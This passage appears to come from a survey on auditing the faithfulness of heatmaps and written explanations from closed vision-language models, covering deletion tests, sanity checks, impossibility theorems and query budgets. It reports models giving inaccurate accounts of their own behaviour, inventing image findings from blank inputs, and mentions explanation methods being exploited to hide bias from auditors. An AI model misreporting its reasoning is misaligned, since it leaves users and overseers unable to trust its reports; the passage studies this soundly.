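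This is useful to outsiders, since anyone can change the filler. It will probably help less with large regions, because averaging inward from the edges of a big hole produces a smooth blur that a model can easily distinguish from a photograph.

ROAR and ROAD also tend to give blurrier maps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed heatmaps with a standard filter. The filter uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The shape of the removed area explains much of this. When they erased half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the erased pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Someone comparing a fine-grained gradient map with a map of large patches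 should therefore convert both to the same regions first, and include a random ranking of those regions.

F-Fidelity, the method from Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs and then removes only a random part of the highlighted area, never more than was masked in training. The fine-tuning changes the model and needs access that most outsiders lack. To check their score, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's output, so they knew in advance how the versions should rank. A caller can run the same check on a deletion score, using any heatmap of a closed model. If a badly scrambled version gets the same score as the original, the score isn't measuring anything useful about that heatmap.

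### Sanity checks without the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap changes when the model changes. In the weight randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the label randomisation test, they compared heatmaps from a network trained on the correct labels with those from a network that had memorised over 95% of its shuffled training labels. The label randomisation test is the source of the zero that Chaszczewicz describes.

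Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in the photograph stayed visible in the map after they randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost immediately. Several of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

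Both tests require changing the weights, so outsiders can't run them on a closed model. Leavitt and Morcos describe a requirement that two networks with identical outputs should get identical heatmaps. Many gradient methods violate it, but a method that relies only on outputs meets it automatically if the masks are the same for both networks. Even then, the choice of masks and the way the heatmap is drawn can affect it more than the model does.

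One substitute for weight randomisation needs no new queries. Suppose a caller has stored 1,000 masks and the model's score for each. Shuffling the scores among the masks breaks the link to the model but keeps the regions, the smoothing and the colour scale. If the regions follow the outline of a dog, a map made from shuffled scores may still look like a dog, and the caller learns how much of the original map's appeal comes from the outlines.

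Other substitutes need more queries:

- **A wrong target.** The caller asks about a different object in the same photograph, and the map should move. This can mislead when the two scores are mirror images of each other, as with GPT-Vision's cat and dog.
- **A different model.** The caller explains a second model that answers the same question differently. Identical maps are a warning sign but not proof of failure, since both models may have used the same price tag and one may have misread it.
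- **A blank image.** The caller runs the same masks over a uniformly grey picture. Any pattern in the map must come from the procedure, or from random variation in the replies.
- **A rival map.** The caller scores an edge detector, or a map that is brightest in the centre, on the same test. A method that can't beat them adds nothing on that test.

Passing a sanity check is weak evidence, because a method that drew a new random pattern for every model would also pass. Failing one isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when the task changed. Chaszczewicz explains that for some combinations of method and task, the network's structure alone can produce a sensible-looking map, even if the method responds to the weights in other cases.

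### Planting the evidence

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used pictures in which the right heatmap was known. Each picture contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good method should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The methods tested mostly did this.

A caller who can't train a closed model to rely on a known part of an image can instead ask a question whose answer depends on that part. For example, the caller can paste a blue card and a red card into a photograph, each with a random digit, and ask for the digit on the blue card. The caller then changes only the blue digit. If the model's answer matches the new digit every time, it must depend on that card, whatever happens inside the model. The answers are single digits, so the caller needs to see only the model's text output.

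The red card helps identify methods that highlight any card. If each picture has 20 regions, a random map would rank the blue card first in about 3 of 60 pictures, and a method that highlights either card equally often would do so in about 30. A method that ranks the blue card first in 38 or more pictures is probably responding to the question, because one that highlights either card equally often would do that less than 3% of the time.

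A program could still pass by reading the question and looking for a blue card, without ever querying the model. A misleading cue can expose such a program. The caller puts a card with the word "cat" on a photograph of a dog and asks what animal is in the picture. If the model says "cat" with the card and "dog" when the card is blank, the word caused the wrong answer. A faithful heatmap then has to highlight the card, although most people would expect it to highlight the animal. A strong model may rarely make this mistake, so the caller may have to try many pictures to get enough cases.

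Chaszczewicz warns that success on planted evidence may not carry over to ordinary photographs. A card is compact and easy to hide, but much real evidence isn't. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the example of a cat's body and its striped pattern, which cover largely the same pixels, so masking can't show which of the two a model used. Planted tests are therefore best for ruling methods out, since a method that can't find a card is unlikely to find anything subtler.

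### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that captures what drove an answer should help someone predict what the model will do when the picture changes. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies this test to models' claims about whether they used the image or the text. It counts a claim as faithful if it matches what the model then does, even when the model gets the task wrong. The same test can be used for heatmaps, and it requires access only to the model's text output.

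In a simple version, every forecaster sees the photograph, the question and the model's answer, and half of them also see the heatmap. All of them then see an altered photograph, perhaps with the ball moved or replaced by a frisbee, and predict the model's new answer. The group without heatmaps is essential because people can often guess the answer from common sense. The mix of alterations also matters, because if 80% of them leave the answer unchanged, a forecaster can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "no change".

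A null result may mean that the heatmap is wrong, or that it is right but hard for people to use. The second possibility could also explain the weak results that Leavitt and Morcos cite. To tell which is true, researchers can replace the people with a fixed rule, such as predicting a new answer whenever the altered region holds more than a fifth of the heatmap's total. If the rule's predictions are accurate and people's aren't, the problem is how the heatmap is presented.

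### Repeating the explanation

Running a method twice with new random masks shows how much of a heatmap is noise. If the top region differs between the two runs, neither heatmap deserves much trust. Reusing the old masks helps to find the cause, because any remaining difference must come from the model's replies or from a change to the model. But a stable heatmap isn't necessarily faithful to the model, since an edge detector gives the same map every time without using the model at all.

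Explanations may also change when a company updates its model, even if the answers stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose leashes and dogs nearly always appear together in the training photographs. One version of a model may rely on the leash and another, equally accurate, on the dog. Any ranking that puts the same feature first for both versions is wrong about one of them. Ranking the two features as tied avoids this error, but leaves the ranking incomplete. So a heatmap that changes after an update may correctly reflect a change in the model.

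### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about Shapley values, integrated gradients and every other attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete, in the paper's sense, if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

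They consider a user who wants to know how the model responds to changes in one feature near its actual value, such as whether it responds at all. The user looks at the attribution and decides. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, and both refer to the worst case over all the models the user considers possible. The theorem states that

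specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves the same, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values farther away. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many kinds of behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

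In a one-feature example, a photograph contains a warning lamp at half brightness, and the baseline is the lamp switched off. Model A gives the answer "alarm" a probability of 0.4 at every brightness. Model B also gives 0.4 with the lamp off and at half brightness, but its probability climbs steeply from 0.2 to 0.6 around half brightness. Completeness requires the lamp's score to equal the probability at half brightness minus the probability with the lamp off, which is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for both models. A user who takes zero to mean that brightness doesn't matter is right about model A but wrong about model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for any two local behaviours and any value of the score.

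Real networks may rarely behave like model B, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on three standard image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did too, although these three sometimes did much better on tabular data. But in the image tests each feature was a single pixel, altered by at most a tenth of its range. Single pixels seldom matter much, so the results are weak evidence about whether heatmaps of whole regions are useful.

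The theorem doesn't cover regions that can only be hidden or visible. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with discrete values only if those features can take more than a few values. But a weaker version of the problem remains. In the fetch example, the Shapley values were 0.75 for the dog and 0.25 for the ball. They would be the same if the dog alone gave a probability of 1.0 and the ball alone 0.5, or if the dog alone gave 0.5 and the ball alone 0. The heatmap can't distinguish these cases, even though hiding the ball would change nothing in the first and halve the probability in the second.

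Bilodeau and colleagues' own way out is to define the question precisely and query the model about it directly. For one feature, n random queries detect a response with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. They take a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and a slope of at most 1, which makes the fraction 0.4. Five queries then give a 92% chance of detection. If ten pixels can change together, the fraction shrinks to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, and a 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries. That agrees with their figure of roughly 20,000.

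Many practical questions take far fewer queries than that. To find out whether hiding a price tag changes the model's answer, a caller only has to compare its answers to two versions of the picture, one with the tag visible and one with it hidden. The theorems rule out reading the result off an all-purpose heatmap, but they don't limit what a caller can learn from this direct test.

### Is query access enough for an audit?

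Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a decision about whether a system is safe or fair. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that none exists. An auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues also note that adversaries can exploit black-box explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based method) to make a biased model look unbiased.

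Some researchers want auditors to have access to the weights and activations, and to documents on how the developer trained and tested the system. To protect trade secrets, a developer could let auditors run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or invite them to work on site. The researchers compare such audits to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors.

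Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about queries. They argue that an auditor can attribute query results to the system itself, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The same audit also works on different systems and after the company changes its training process. But they call query access a minimum, and they agree that it can't reveal a developer's intentions and that auditors will often need more, such as token probabilities.

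Internal access doesn't make an explanation faithful either. Guided backpropagation uses a network's gradients, yet it failed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. An auditor would need the weights to run those tests, and could also use them to look for causes that no heatmap can show. Queries are enough to test a narrow claim about behaviour, such as whether hiding a region of the image changes the answer.

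Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it must prove otherwise. For a heatmap, a reasonable presumption is that its top region matters no more than any other, and whoever developed the method has to show that it does.

### A worked protocol

If the model returns only text, the most thorough test would be to draw 300 images at random, divide each into 20 regions, hide each region in turn and collect 60 replies for each masked image. This takes 300 × 20 × 60 = 360,000 queries, plus 18,000 for the unmasked originals. Sixty replies are usually enough to detect a fall in an answer's frequency from 90% to 70%. At the earlier example price of $0.0021 per query, the 360,000 queries cost $756, and at 500 requests a minute they take 12 hours. Researchers can use the results to grade any number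 of heatmaps for the same images.

Most regions probably don't matter, and the caller can often stop testing them early. One rule is to drop a region if, with it removed, at least nine of the first ten replies still give the original answer. If the model normally gives that answer 90% of the time, this rule drops 74% of the irrelevant regions. If two regions per image matter and 18 don't, the total falls to about 157,000. But the rule also drops 15% of the regions whose removal lowers the answer's frequency to 70%.

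To check a heatmap's top-ranked region, the caller needs to test only that region and a control region of similar size, chosen at random from the rest. With 60 replies each, this takes 36,000 queries.

**Pairing.** The caller hides the two regions in separate copies of the same photograph and compares the results. Differences in how hard the photographs are then cancel out, and the unmasked originals are no longer necessary. Pairing also makes most of the replies unnecessary, because the aim is now an average over 300 images and not a verdict on each one. Suppose the true gap between the two regions varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the model gives its original answer about 80% of the time. With k replies per version, the standard error of the average gap is

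√[(0.30² + 2 × 0.16/k) / 300]

This is 1.8 percentage points with 60 replies and 2.3 with five. Using five replies is nearly as precise and takes 3,000 queries in total, a twelfth as many as using 60.

The caller can also plan one early check of the results, after 100 images, and stop the study if the gap is significant at the 0.1% level. That requires a gap of about 13 points. If the true gap is 20 points, the study will stop at this check about 96% of the time. The caller has to fix this rule in advance, because checking after every image and stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level produces too many false positives.

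| Design | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 regions, 60 replies | 360,000 | $756 |
| All 20 regions, dropping clear cases after 10 replies | about 157,000 | $330 |
| Top region and control, 60 replies | 36,000 | $76 |
| Top region and control, 5 replies | 3,000 | $6.30 |
| The same, stopped after 100 images | 1,000 | $2.10 |

Some of the savings should go toward harder comparisons. Adding the most central region and the region with the most edges as baselines doubles the 3,000 queries to 6,000, and repeating everything with a second filler doubles them again to 12,000, or about $25. Generating the heatmaps may cost far more, since RISE with 8,000 masks for each of the 300 images would take 2.4 million queries, or about $5,000.

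The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose hiding the region a heatmap ranks highest lowers the answer's frequency by 20 percentage points more than hiding a random region, but only 2 points more than hiding the centre of the picture. The heatmap is clearly better than chance, but the 2-point difference is within the margin of error, so the caller could have done about as well by choosing the centre of every picture.

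## Can the model's own written explanation be relied on?

The cheapest way to explain an answer is to ask the model for its reason. This takes one more query, or none if the prompt asks for the answer and the reason together, and it works with text-only access. At the example prices given earlier, a request that returns 150 tokens of explanation costs about $0.0035, compared with $8.74 for greedy search on one image. A self-explanation can also name things that a heatmap can't show, such as a sepia tone. But the model generates it like any other text, so it can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

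### Changing the feature that the model cites

If a model bases its answer on a yellow traffic light, changing the light should change the answer. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, turn this idea into an automatic test with four stages:

1. The model answers a question about a photograph, then explains its answer in five or six sentences using the most important visual feature.
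2. A separate language model picks out the cited feature and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor makes the change, ideally leaving everything else alone.
4. The model answers and explains again, and the separate language model judges both replies.

The judge gives the new answer a 1 if it fits the edited picture, and the new explanation a 1 if it acknowledges the change. Otherwise, each gets a 0. The final score is the product of the two, so a feature passes only if both get a 1.

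One of their edits turns a yellow light green. Suppose the question was what a driver should do, and the model answered "slow down" because of the yellow light. A strict judge might score these replies to the edited picture as follows:

| New reply | Answer | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on, because the light is green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow down, because the light is yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
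| Slow down; the light is green, but a child is near the road | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive on, because the road is clear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three zeros mean different things. In the second row, the model may have ignored the light, or the editor may have failed to change it. In the third, the light and the child may each have been enough for the original answer, so the first explanation was incomplete but not necessarily false. In the last row, changing the light did change the answer, as the first explanation implied, and the score is zero only because the second explanation left the light out.

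Ding and colleagues ran the test on 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require outside knowledge.

| Model | Answer follows | Reason follows | Both follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.604 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.599 | 0.503 | 0.435 |

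Gemini failed on about 33% of the edits. The first two columns imply that in 22% of all cases, neither its answer nor its reason followed the edit. A botched or undetected edit would produce the same result, so the true rate of unfaithful reasons could be well below 33%.

The score depends about as much on the separate language model that writes the edits and judges the replies as on the model being tested. Gemini scored 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role and 0.555 with Qwen3-235B, a drop slightly larger than Gemini's lead over the best open model. Changing the image editor made much less difference. Because the language model does both jobs, we can't tell which one caused the drop. Ding and colleagues recommend using the more powerful language model. That may be right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was judging a model from its own family, and they report no human ratings that would show which judge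 was more accurate.

The sample is also small, at 120 images. If each image counts as one pass or fail, Gemini's lead of 0.115 over Qwen2.5-VL has a margin of error of about 0.12, though comparing the models on the same images probably narrows it. The published intervals can't show whether the lead is due to chance, because one of them, ±0.013, is far too narrow to include the variation between images.

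### Does the explanation draw on the same input as the answer?

With access to token probabilities, a researcher can compute one attribution for the answer and another for the explanation, then compare them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, did this for four open models with 7 billion weights each. They estimated a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, averaged these values over the words the model wrote, and then summed the absolute values separately for text and image.

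Text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total when the models answered questions about photographs from VQA, a standard dataset. Its share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, and it fell more when they reasoned before answering than when they explained afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this inconsistent, because the models answer without relying much on the image and then use it more to justify the answer.

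The image can still matter a lot when the text has a high share. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone, 0 from the image alone and 0.9 from both. The Shapley value is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 for the text and (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2 for the image, so the text gets 78% of the credit even though adding the image nearly doubled the probability of the right answer. A faithful explanation can also rely more on the image than the answer did, because describing a ball in mid-air depends on the picture more than answering "fetch" does.

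The second measure, CC-SHAP, is more informative because it compares how the answer and the explanation draw on each part of the input. It is 1 if they draw on the same parts in the same way, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. On multiple-choice questions about captions, the three older models had negative scores and the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had a positive one. Two of the older models also scored above zero on questions with free-form answers. Most closed models don't offer the access this measure needs, so outsiders would have to approximate it by counting replies.

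### Does the model know what it is missing?

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* tests a narrower kind of self-explanation, and its ten models include GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, the model sees a film's plot summary without the poster and names the film's genres. It also states which genres it would name with the poster, and whether the summary is enough. The researchers then supply the poster and compare. These are the median results:

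| Task | Inputs | Change predicted | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Maximum flow through a network | Table of numbers, drawing | 0% | 34.4% |
| Even, odd or neither | Formula, graph of the function | 0% | 7.4% |

The answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed. The two commercial models therefore show the same bias as the open ones.

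The figure for films probably exaggerates the problem. Adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change, and about 60% of the open models' answers changed when a request for a self-report was added to the prompt, even though the inputs were the same. Many answers that changed when the poster was added might therefore have changed anyway. The prompt also led the models to predict less change by telling them to repeat their answer if the poster would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two open models, the median predicted change rose from 10% to 32%, still less than half of the actual 69%.

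The network task shows more clearly what goes wrong. Both models solved far more problems from the table than from the drawing, even though the two contain the same information. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 81.3% from the table and 39.1% from the drawing, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 96.9% and 73.4%. A model that has one format is right that the other adds no new information, but its prediction that nothing would change is wrong because it reads the two formats with different success.

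Something similar happened when the models had all six camera views of a driving scene and stated what they would have answered from each set of three. GPT-5.6 Terra's statements implied that only one set would have led to its answer on 65.4% of questions, and nearly always picked out the set with the view that human annotators considered decisive. When the researchers actually supplied each set alone, this was true of only 15.4% of questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 84.6% and 34.6%. Both models therefore misdescribed their own behaviour on at least half of the 52 questions, even though they were very good at finding the camera a person would point to. (The researchers ran both models without extended reasoning, which might have improved their reports.)

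### What medical explanations have shown

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, the vision version of GPT-4, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe each image, recall relevant knowledge and reason to an answer, and physicians checked each part against the official solution. GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, about as often as physicians working without references (77.8%), but 35.5% of its right answers came with a flawed explanation. Most of the errors were in the image descriptions, such as counting three CT scans when there were two.

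*Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reported a seemingly better result. Health professionals compared GPT-4V's explanations with experts' on 150 questions for medical students, without knowing who wrote which. When GPT-4V answered correctly, they preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, with 61 ties. When it answered incorrectly, they never preferred its explanation, and 42 of its 55 explanations misread the image. The studies used different questions, but the method probably also explains some of the contrast, because someone choosing between two explanations can easily miss an error that a physician with the official solution would find.

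Neither study measured faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. GPT-4V could miscount the scans and still base its diagnosis on the right lesion, or describe the lesion accurately after guessing the diagnosis from the patient's age and symptoms.

Blank images are a better test, because a finding that isn't in the picture can't have led to the answer. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, GPT-5-mini was given a blank in place of a chest X-ray. It still correctly concluded that round spots on the X-ray were electrodes, citing their regular spacing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o also invented findings. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that other leading models, including GPT-5, did the same on medical questions with the images removed. Both groups read the explanations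 for patterns but didn't report how often each one occurred, so these cases don't show how common the failure is.

Refusing to answer is often better than guessing, but accuracy scores count a refusal as wrong. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed needed the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, largely because it declined to choose an answer.

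Checking that the explanation agrees with the answer doesn't help much, because a model that misreads an image can easily write a matching explanation. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on assigning breast X-rays to standard assessment categories. The answer and the category implied by the explanation were usually either both right or both wrong. On one dataset, both were wrong for 56% to 92% of the images, depending on the model.

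### Scores for people who can't see the image

A blind person who asks an app about a photograph can't check the app's explanation against the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores to help such users decide whether to trust an answer.

The first, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's visual details that a second model, GPT-4o, confirms from the image. A language model first turns each detail into a yes-or-no question for GPT-4o to answer. The second, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the other possible answers. A program hides the answer wherever the explanation mentions it, then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option.

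In their example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph was taken at noon, citing short shadows and a clock but not the time it shows. Half of the details in the explanation match the image, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, and the other options hardly at all, so contrastiveness is about 0.98/1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.29, which should make a user suspicious.

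In a user study, people judged answers without seeing the images. Showing them this combined score along with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The score worked less well on photographs taken by blind people, where GPT-4o's right answers scored slightly lower on average than its wrong ones (a difference of 0.08, which could be chance).

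The scores estimate whether an answer is correct, and a faithful explanation can get low values for both. If a model misjudged the time because it misread the shadows, a faithful explanation would get a low visual fidelity score. The method also requires a second model that can see the image, and an app with access to one could instead ask it the original question and compare the answers.

### Evidence that explanations help

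Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for relying on self-explanations. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven sets of yes-or-no decisions described in text. In one set, the model reads a patient's age, symptoms and test results, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first model's decision about a similar patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it.

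They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the result is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predicting models, the improvement by this measure ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

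Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the improvement was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. This supports the idea that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack, but roughly 90% of the benefit was available from a model without that knowledge.

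Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car with failed brakes would kill four men if it went straight on or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this, with an average improvement of 6.0%, and most on diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8%.

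### Why the studies seem to disagree

These results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Mayne and colleagues measure whether an explanation is better than none, on average. A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% is still wrong one time in five, so a useful explanation can leave out a lot or be false in many individual cases. Ding and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a reason passes only if changing the one feature it cites changes the answer. But they didn't measure how often features chosen without the explanation would pass. If someone who had never read Gemini's reasons could pick features that passed as often, Gemini's score of 0.674 would mean the reasons added nothing. Changing an uncited feature in the same photographs would help settle this.

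In the missing-input study, models have to predict their response to something they haven't seen, which is harder than explaining an answer they have already given. The medical studies mostly test whether the explanation describes the image correctly.

The favourable result also comes from text. A model that reads "age 45" in a patient's record is unlikely to misread it, but a model explaining a photograph must first describe it correctly, and GPT-4V's flawed explanations failed most often at that step. Mayne and colleagues' design would also work on photographs, with edited pictures in place of similar patients. Until someone runs that test on current closed models, an improvement of 11% to 37% is at best a reasonable guess for images.

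### Checking a written reason against a heatmap

A heatmap and a written explanation can be checked against each other when the explanation names something with a definite place in the picture. *GLIMPSE* (2025) shows heatmaps in which a model's correct answer depended on the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. If that model explained its answer by describing the players, the mismatch would be worth investigating. The caller could hide the players in one copy of the image, the court lines in another and a control region of similar size in a third. With 59 replies for each copy, this takes 177 queries and costs about $0.37 at the example prices.

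A mismatch between the heatmap and the written explanation doesn't by itself prove that either is wrong. In the fetch example, the heatmap highlights mainly the dog, but the written explanation might reasonably cite the ball. Hiding either one makes "fetch" less likely, so both matter. If hiding the ball had changed nothing, the written reason would be in doubt, unless something else in the picture, such as a thrower's raised arm, was enough to make up for the missing ball.

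Agreement between the closed model's written explanation and a surrogate model's heatmap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can match what people expect. If the question mentions an umbrella, for example, that alone may lead the heatmap to highlight the umbrella and the closed model to cite it.

A heatmap can't confirm a reason that doesn't refer to a particular part of the image, such as when a model calls a photograph old because its colours are faded, or a street quiet because there are no cars. The caller can test these reasons by restoring the colours or adding a few cars, then asking again. Written reasons can also help the caller choose what to edit. If a heatmap highlights a cat without showing whether its shape or its stripes mattered, and the written reason mentions the stripes, the caller can start by editing the stripes.
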